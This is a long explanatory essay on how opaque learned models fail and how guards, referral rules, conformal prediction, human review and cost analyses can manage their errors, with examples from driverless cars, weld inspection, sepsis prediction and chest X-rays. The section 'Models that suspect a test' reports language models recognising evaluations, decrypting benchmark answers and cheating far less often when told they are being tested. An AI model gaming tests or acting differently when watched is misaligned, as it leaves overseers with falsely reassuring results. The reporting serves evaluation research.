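Designers can reduce needless stops, but each method has a drawback. The main system can avoid even safe manoeuvres if they would set off the backup, but the car then drives less well. A middle layer can change lanes before the backup reacts to the box, but that layer needs learned perception, so it can't be fully assured. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several backups for different conditions, such as one that uses radar and braking in heavy traffic and another that uses cameras and speed control on a motorway. The car then has to recognise reliably which conditions it is in.

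### Why different detectors fail together

Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 10,000 will both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million only if they fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the two rates this way. Nobody can run enough tests to show that the detectors fail independently at such low rates, and there is good reason to expect that they don't, because some scenes are hard for any detector.

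The effect can be very large. Suppose that 1% of obstacles are hard, and that each of two detectors misses 90% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest. Each then misses about 100 obstacles in 10,000. They miss about 81 of the same obstacles, nearly all of them hard, so the second detector prevents only about a fifth of the first one's misses, even if the two share no code or training data. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle only about once in 10,000.

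In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a scene. They think developers will keep finding new strange cases, however many they collect. Still, they accept that combining different perception systems is generally more reliable than using one, and that engineers can establish modest confidence that the systems are independent.

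When both kinds of error are serious, the designer also has to decide what the system does when its detectors disagree. The table uses two detectors, each with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a 1% base rate, and the optimistic assumption that the detectors fail independently.

| Rule, for 10,000 cases | Misses | False alarms | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5 | 495 | 0 |
| Two detectors, alarm if either reports the condition | 0.25 | 965 | 0 |
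| Two detectors, alarm only if both report it | 9.75 | 25 | 0 |
| Two detectors, refer the case if they disagree | 0.25 | 25 | 950 |

Adding a second detector without referral reduces one type of error and increases the other. An emergency brake follows the "either" rule, since it can stop the car whatever the main system has decided. Referral reduces both types of error, but someone has to handle the 950 referred cases. If the two detectors always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and every row would match the first.

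Guards suit fast decisions that have a safe fallback. A self-driving car at speed has no time to refer a decision to a person, so its guard needs a safe action to take, and stopping is usually safe enough. Abstention is better for slower decisions where neither answer is safe. When a surgeon is deciding whether to operate, both operating and waiting can kill the patient, but there is usually time to order another test or ask a colleague.

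### The abstention rule

Suppose that referring a case costs r and always leads to the right decision. If the probability of the condition is p, the three options have these expected costs:

- decide "negative": p × C_FN
- decide "positive": (1 − p) × C_FP
- refer the case: r

Referral has a lower expected loss than "negative" when p is above r / C_FN, and a lower expected loss than "positive" when p is below 1 − r / C_FP. So the system should decide "negative" below the first threshold, decide "positive" above the second, and refer everything in between.

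If a miss costs £100,000, a false alarm £10,000 and a referral £350, the band runs from 0.35% to 96.5%. It is wide because a referral is cheap compared with either error. As referrals become more expensive the band narrows, and at about £9,090 its two edges meet at 9.1%, the ordinary threshold for these costs. Above that price the system should never refer. Rabanser (2025) describes an earlier version of this rule in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on models that abstain. Chow published that version in 1957. It assumes that all errors cost the same, and the system answers only if its most likely answer is probable enough.

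Even with a band this wide, the system can decide most cases itself. If the base rate is 1% and the 95/95 model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the rule refers about 990 of 10,000 cases. The system then misses two or three sick people and raises almost no false alarms, at a total cost of about £600,000. With the best single threshold and no referrals, the same model misses 17 sick people, raises 95 false alarms and costs about £2.7 million.

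These figures assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses a share m of sick people and raises false alarms on a share f of healthy ones, a referral really costs

r + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP.

With both shares at 5%, the band shrinks to between 0.9% and 63%, and the total cost doubles to about £1.2 million. That is still less than half the cost of deciding every case automatically. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the referred cases are hard for the model, and many of them may be hard for a human reviewer too.

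### Why the rule needs calibration

The rule compares the model's probability with two fixed thresholds, so a badly calibrated model will refer the wrong cases. Small errors matter especially at the lower threshold. If patients to whom the model gives a 0.2% chance of disease really have a 2% chance, the system will clear them at an expected cost of £2,000 each to avoid a £350 referral. To show that the true rate among cleared patients is below 0.35%, a hospital would have to follow up about 860 of them and find no disease in any, by the 3/n formula. A model that is well calibrated in one hospital may also be badly calibrated in another.

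Calibration isn't enough either, because common methods of recalibrating a yes-or-no model change its probabilities but keep the cases in the same order. If the model ranks a patient with a tumour among the safest in the clinic, recalibration can't bring her into the referral band without bringing in most of the healthy patients too. Rabanser shows that closing this part of the gap between a real model and an ideal one requires a better ranking. Training several networks and averaging their answers can provide one, but it takes a lot of computation. Rabanser's method takes less. It saves copies of a single network during training and finds cases where their predictions disagree, which the final network is more likely to get wrong.

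Abstention can also be abused. Rabanser shows that a company could train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while staying accurate overall. A lender could then turn away people in that group and cite the model's uncertainty as the reason. The proposed defence is an independent check of calibration, because a model with artificially low confidence will be right more often than its stated probabilities imply.

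### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. Suppose developers want 95% reliability and have 999 labelled cases that they didn't use for training. They score how badly the model did on each case, for example as one minus the probability it gave to the true answer. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as a cut-off. For a new patient, the method lists every answer whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. The system can act if the list contains only "tumour" or only "no tumour", and it refers the case if the list contains both or neither.

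The list will include the true answer at least 95% of the time, however poor or opaque the model is. This requires only that the new case and the held-back cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. A new scanner or a different group of patients can break this condition.

This guarantee does not limit false positives and false negatives separately, because it is an average over all patients. When only 1% are sick, a method that always lists "no tumour" meets it easily. Developers can fix this by setting separate cut-offs for sick and healthy patients, but then they need enough held-back patients in each group. To promise that the list leaves out "tumour" for at most one sick patient in 1,000, and still be able to rule anything out, they need at least 999 sick patients in the held-back data.

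The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases the system decides. Suppose the method lists both answers for 9,000 of 10,000 patients and a single answer for the other 1,000. The 9,000 lists with both answers must include the correct one, so the method can be wrong about 500 of the remaining 1,000 patients and still reach 95%. A bad model can meet the guarantee by referring nearly everyone and guessing about the rest. Buyers should ask how many cases the system decides, and how often it produces false positives and false negatives among them.

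### Inspecting welds

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) give a real example with prices in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* Some of them work for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The team trained a neural network to classify X-ray images of welds as sound or as having one of three defects: cracking, porosity (trapped gas bubbles) or lack of penetration (the molten metal didn't fill the joint). The table shows its results on 246 test images, with the true state of the welds along the top.

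| Network's answer | Truly sound | Truly cracked | Truly porous | Truly lacking penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 72 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Cracking | 1 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity | 4 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Lack of penetration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

The network classified 231 images (94%) correctly. It passed nine of the 169 defective welds as sound and flagged five of the 77 sound welds as defective.

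Having a person examine an image costs £350. Repairs cost £500 for porosity, £1,000 for cracking and £3,000 for lack of penetration. If lack of penetration goes unrepaired, the resulting failure costs about £97,500 on average, across common leaks and rarer, much more expensive ruptures. Di Francesco and colleagues put the cost of a missed crack at half that and the cost of missed porosity at a tenth.

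They also allow for the small size of the test by adding one imaginary image to every cell of the table. The network caught all 60 welds with lack of penetration, but its estimated chance of missing the next one is still 1 in 64. That chance accounts for about £1,500 of the cost of each such weld.

The table compares the expected cost per weld, including repairs and failures, of three inspection methods. In manual inspection, a person examines every image. In automatic inspection, the network decides alone. In hybrid inspection, a person checks an image only if the network reports cracking or lack of penetration.

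| True state | Manual | Automatic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for all three types of defect, so the best method depends on how many welds are sound. If the three types are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The threshold is 82.4% if every defect is porosity and 87.2% if every defect is cracking.

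On a project with 1,000 welds, 95% of them sound and the defects evenly divided, the hybrid would cost about £217,000 and manual inspection £425,000. The hybrid would also leave about four defective welds in the structure. The calculation includes the expected cost of those defects, but the savings may not go to the people who work next to the pipe and bear the risk.

The hybrid's human review removes expensive false alarms but does not catch misses, because the inspector checks only alarms. The network classed all nine missed defects in the test as sound, so none would have reached the inspector. The abstention rule would also send the inspector welds that the network passed without much confidence. At these prices, an inspection is worth paying for whenever the chance of a crack is above about 0.7%.

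The study also assumes that the human inspector never makes a mistake. Di Francesco and colleagues say this is unrealistic, and chose it to give the network the hardest possible competition. At their prices, an inspector who missed more than about 4% of cracks would cost more per cracked weld than the network working alone. The inspectors who passed the Honolulu fan blade didn't know how many cracks they missed, and a firm in that position can't tell which column of the table to choose.

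### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation requires firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A firm must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators can therefore consider an opaque model without demanding perfection or a full understanding of it. The firm has to compare the model with the alternatives, including the existing method, which also has risks.

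Di Francesco and colleagues apply the test to how much more testing a firm should pay for. They compare the expected cost of the best inspection method given what the firm knows now with the expected cost if the firm could learn the network's true error rates before choosing. The difference is the most that further testing could be worth. It is £5,107 for 100 welds with lack of penetration, and zero for sound welds because no plausible result would change the choice of method.

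This is a useful way to direct a testing budget because it favours tests that could change a decision over tests that only make an estimate more precise. But it stops testing as soon as the cost exceeds the expected benefit, and a cost just above the benefit would not normally count as "disproportionate". In British practice, a firm is expected to pay for a precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk, so a firm that stopped testing at £5,107 might have made the cheapest choice without meeting the legal standard.

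### How well language models abstain

Language models, now the most widely used opaque systems, can abstain by saying that they don't know. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often they do. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The company reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. The rest of those questions are ones it declined to answer or answered only partially. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were wrong.

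In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. We can use the published scores to work out roughly how each model dealt with 100 questions. The last column applies the earlier prices of £10,000 for a wrong answer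 and £350 for a referral.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | £120,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | £180,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | £60,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | £40,000 |

At these prices, the model that answers the fewest questions correctly is the cheapest to use. The net score ranks the models differently because it counts a wrong answer as only twice as bad as declining, whereas here it is about 29 times as bad. The choice between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon changes when a wrong answer costs about four times as much as a referral. A firm that chose a top-ranked model without considering its own costs could easily choose the wrong one.

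Models have improved quickly. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best net score is now 67, although the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. But more knowledgeable models aren't always more willing to abstain. The results page lists a rate of 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, far below the rates of the most knowledgeable models. It lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort and 11% with high effort, so a buyer has to test the exact setting it plans to use.

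Factual questions are also an easier test of abstention than most high-stakes decisions, because each has an agreed answer. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for models that make decisions, which includes questions with an option to decline. The index also tests whether reordering or rewording the options changes a model's decision. An operator could use the same check as a simple guard and refer any case in which the order of the options changes the answer. But this check would miss a mistake that the model makes in every version of a question.

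## How learned models fail outside their test conditions

A guard or a referral rule helps only if there is a sign that the model may be wrong. Critics say learned models are brittle because a change that people would hardly notice, such as a different X-ray machine, can multiply a model's errors without lowering its confidence. Ordinary tests don't reveal this because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases.

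### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Training favours whatever reduces the error, so a model may learn the shortcut instead of the signs of the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana score is uncertain because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

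The high score was misleading even without the Indiana images. On Mount Sinai's images alone the network's AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH's alone it was 0.733. The combined score was higher because it included many comparisons between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH, and a network can get these right by recognising the hospital. A rule that only ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospital systems.

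Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was at each of the two hospitals that supplied the training data, while keeping the overall rate the same. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the network scored higher at those two hospitals but not in Indiana, so a buyer who compared only the scores from those two hospitals would have chosen the worse design.

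This shortcut causes both kinds of error. The network scores patients from the low-pneumonia hospital too low, so it misses sick people there, and it wrongly flags healthy people at the other hospital.

Newer and larger models still encode which medical centre an image came from. Pathology now relies on foundation models, which developers train on huge collections of unlabelled tissue images and then adapt to specific tasks. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) examined 20 of these models. On the main dataset, a simple classifier could identify the medical centre from a model's internal representation of a patch of tissue with 91% to 100% accuracy. They also checked whether each patch's representation was closer to that of the same type of tissue from another centre or a different type from the same centre. The centre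 mattered at least as much as the tissue for 9% of patches in the best model and 99% in the worst.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) rightly warns that a model may be able to detect which hospital an image came from without relying on that information for a diagnosis. To test reliance, Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which tumours were increasingly concentrated in particular hospitals. Classifiers built on the models that grouped image patches by hospital generally lost the most accuracy.

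Models can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model that relies on drains will find patients who have already been diagnosed. In an older study, a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for a classifier built on a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. The classifier was still overconfident, and the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images they inspected, three showed a drain but were labelled "no drain". *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one such model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays partly by detecting pacemaker wires and heart-monitor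 leads. Patients without drains or wires are often still undiagnosed, and a model that depends on these cues will tend to miss them.

### Underspecification

Even when the data contain no strong shortcut, they may not determine which model the developers get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. These models belong to the Rashomon set, in which Rudin hopes to find a readable model.

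D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random starting point. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs hardly helped to predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

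The team found the same problem in a network for detecting diabetic eye disease. It made ten versions and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Two versions had almost identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought either version based on the usual test could not have known which one it was getting.

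In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that two learned thermometers can both pass the usual checks and still disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, in which case it isn't clear that either one measures temperature.

Underspecification is in one way easier to fix than a shortcut. Removing a shortcut usually lowers the score on the original test, as it would have for the pneumonia model that learned about asthma. But if many models have the same score, developers who know which conditions to test may be able to choose one that also works with new cameras, without lowering that score.

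### The Epic sepsis model

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a model is used on differ from those in its training and test data. The best-known example in medicine is a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can quickly cause organ failure. A false alarm leads to unnecessary antibiotics and takes staff away from other patients.

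Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It also raised alarms in 6,971 stays, and about 6,100 of those were false. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

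Part of the fall in performance came from measuring something different. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alarms that came after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition wasn't useful to hospitals.

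The model's performance also depended on the patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside studies.

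This is weak evidence against complex models, because Epic's original model was a logistic regression. It was opaque to hospitals mainly because Epic owned it. In 2022, Epic replaced it with boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret, and let each hospital tune them on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. The table shows its results when each site sets the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

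| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers the alarm | Share of patients without sepsis who get an alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it copied Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would raise many more false alarms if it copied Michigan's threshold of 14. All four sites had already tuned the model to their own patients. The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, since doctors who saw an alarm may have ordered the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

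### Why moving the threshold isn't enough

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, but when the patients or the equipment change, both error rates can rise at once.

Suppose the 95/95 screening model is used again, with a 1% base rate and a cost of £100,000 for a miss and £10,000 for a false alarm, but a new scanner produces blurrier images. The scores of the sick and the healthy still follow bell curves of equal width, but the curves move closer together, so a balanced threshold would now give only 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity.

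| Situation, for 10,000 cases | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, best threshold | 17 | 95 | £2.7 million |
| New scanner, same threshold | 38 | 444 | £8.3 million |
| New scanner, best new threshold | 56 | 158 | £7.2 million |

The hospital's misses more than double and its false alarms more than quadruple, even though it has not changed the software. Moving to the best new threshold removes only about a fifth of the extra cost. The rest remains because the model is worse at telling the two groups apart.

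The model's probabilities are also wrong now. Patients it gives an 80% chance of disease have about a 28% chance, and those it gives 0.1% have about 0.25%. The alarm still goes off at a stated 9.1%, which was the right threshold for balancing the costs of false positives and false negatives, but patients given 9.1% now have a 3.9% chance of disease. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate wouldn't help, because the base rate hasn't changed.

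Calibration failures in practice can be much larger. Zech and colleagues measured the slope of the true pneumonia rate against the predicted rate, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. Across their combinations of training and test hospitals, the slope ranged from 0.047 to 10.4.

### Adversarial inputs

The failures described so far are accidental, but someone can also deliberately alter an input to make a model err, often with changes too small for a person to notice. An input altered this way is called adversarial.

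A very simple model shows how tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 50,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If random noise changes every pixel by 0.005, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.01. But if somebody brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens the rest by the same 0.005, the total moves by 2.5, more than 200 times as far. If the total is the logarithm of the odds of disease, that turns a 10% chance into about 58%. Deep networks are more complicated, but tiny changes can add up in them too.

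Random testing offers little protection against an attacker, who doesn't pick cases at random. A model that errs on one random case in a million could still fail every time against someone who has found a weakness. How much this matters depends on who gains from an error. Fraudsters gain whenever a bank's model misses a fraudulent payment, and a dishonest supplier might want a cracked blade to pass inspection, but few people would profit from hiding a tumour.

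One defence is to block anything suspicious, which reduces misses but raises more false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes learned filters that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests in areas such as hacking. Anthropic gave the filters a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical way around them. The filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to be triggered than those on Claude Opus 5.

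### The same mistake everywhere

When two radiologists read a scan, one may notice what the other missed. Running a second copy of the same network on the same image with the same settings provides no such check, because it does the same arithmetic and reaches the same answer.

If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is worth about as much as averaging those of

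n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model that were forecasting events. Ten copies were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, even though language models can vary their answers. Together the ten were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one model alone.

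Models from different companies tend to make similar errors, so buying from several companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

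Human judges aren't fully independent either, because they learn from the same textbooks and struggle with the same difficult cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that, on a set of skin images, dermatologists tended to be right and wrong about the same patients even more than a group of different models did. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that hard questions can make unconnected models fail together, as hard scenes do with obstacle detectors. These are good reasons not to overstate how independent people are, and not to treat every shared error as a sign of copying. But they concern different people and different models, and identical copies of one model are still the extreme case of shared failure.

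These failures are more serious when many hospitals use the same model. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using its new sepsis model. Local tuning makes the versions somewhat different, but a fault in the shared design could affect all of them at once. Doctors might make as many mistakes in total, but they would be less likely to all start making the same new mistake at the same time.

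### Reducing brittleness

Larger and more varied training sets help. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger network that had first learned from 300 million images. Accuracy rose from 19.7% with the smaller network to 55.5% with the bigger one on pixelated photographs, and from 26% to 52% on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. On ordinary photographs, it rose by only about ten points. But the differences between copies remained, and they grew on low-contrast images.

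The evidence from pathology is similar. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 models in which those trained on more data tended to be less sensitive to which medical centre an image came from, with a correlation of 0.692. None was completely robust, and standardising the colours and correcting the models' representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

Retesting a model at each site is the most direct remedy for differences between hospitals. Michigan's part of the Epic study collected 1,345 cases of sepsis in four months, enough to measure the miss rate to within a few percentage points. A small clinic looking for a rare cancer could need years to collect enough cases. A result can also go out of date at the same site. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for finding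 COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, with the second set extending almost a year later.

Hospitals can also watch for shift without waiting to learn who was sick. In the scanner example, the old images produce about 178 alarms per 10,000 cases and the blurrier ones about 506, so staff could notice the change within a thousand or so cases. But if only the sick patients' scores fall, misses still rise from 17 to 38 while alarms drop only from 178 to 157, which could easily be chance. A count of alarms is therefore much better at revealing extra false positives than extra false negatives. More elaborate monitors compare the images themselves, but they can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Wong and colleagues say there is still no standard solution for when clinicians change their behaviour in response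 to a model.

Ordinary programs and people fail in new conditions too. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4, whose flight path had never produced such high sideways speeds. Programmers had written that software by hand, and engineers could read it. The inspectors who attributed the Honolulu crack to paint also faced something outside their experience. But people sometimes have the advantage of noticing that a situation is strange. A driver who sees an unfamiliar shape on the road can slow down without knowing what it is, whereas a model may classify the shape with full confidence.

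### Models that suspect a test

Testing the newest language models can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reported cases in which the model recognised a test of its web research and decrypted the answers, so its results in those cases didn't measure how well it does research.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested has since become more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic says such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In the essay, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication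 of the effect's size or even its direction.

A small experiment suggests that a model can misbehave much less often when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when its instructions said the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. But if the same thing happened in a safety test, the result could understate the failure rate almost fivefold, and repeating the test would only make people more confident in the wrong number.

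This problem matters for language models that make decisions or act on their own, so their operators also need error counts from real use. It doesn't affect a network that only classifies X-rays of welds, because such a network can't detect that it is being tested.

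## Whether explanations and human review catch the errors

Most positions in this debate rely to some extent on people, such as hospital staff, noticing a model's faults when testing has missed them. Rudin expects people to find faults in a model they can read, and the referral rule sends doubtful cases to a reviewer who is supposed to get them right. Since 2018, controlled experiments have tested how well people catch a model's errors. The results are mostly discouraging, though they vary with the task and the person's experience.

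A reviewer can accept a wrong output or override a right one, and each mistake can produce either kind of error.

| Model's output | If the reviewer accepts it | If the reviewer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | Correct | Miss |
| False alarm | False alarm | Correct |
| Correct all-clear | Correct | False alarm |
| Miss | Miss | Correct |

Suppose a screening model has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of the 10,000 cases it screens are positive. A reviewer checks every output, corrects half of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. Misses rise from 5 to about 7, and false alarms from 495 to about 718. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so the reviewer introduces more errors than they fix. To reduce errors, this reviewer would have to override fewer than one in 38 correct outputs.

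### Readable models and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 Americans recruited online predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, with either two or eight inputs, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

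People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. When they added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also did better in an experiment that asked them to estimate every price before they saw the model.

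The participants also made the opposite mistake. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but would have done better still, on average, by leaving the model's predictions alone.

The participants were members of the public guessing prices, with no patients at risk, and the study doesn't refute Rudin. The doctors who found the asthma rule examined the pneumonia model before anyone used it, and they had time to ask whether each rule made sense. That is a different job from using a formula while working through a stream of cases. The experiments suggest that a readable model is more useful to the people who approve it than to those who have to catch its errors one at a time.

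### Explanations of a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the model.

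One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction.

| Clinicians' accuracy (73.0% without AI) | No explanation | With heatmap |
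|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | up 2.9 points | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points | down 9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is possible. But even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

If every case counts equally, these figures imply that a hospital should switch the model off once more than about 20% of cases have biased predictions, or about 33% if clinicians see heatmaps. Below those rates, the model would still raise average accuracy, but its errors would fall on particular patients, in this case the very old.

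Explanations may add little even when the model is sound. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of what had influenced it, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Some favourable studies don't test whether explanations help people reject bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, gave participants only correct advice.

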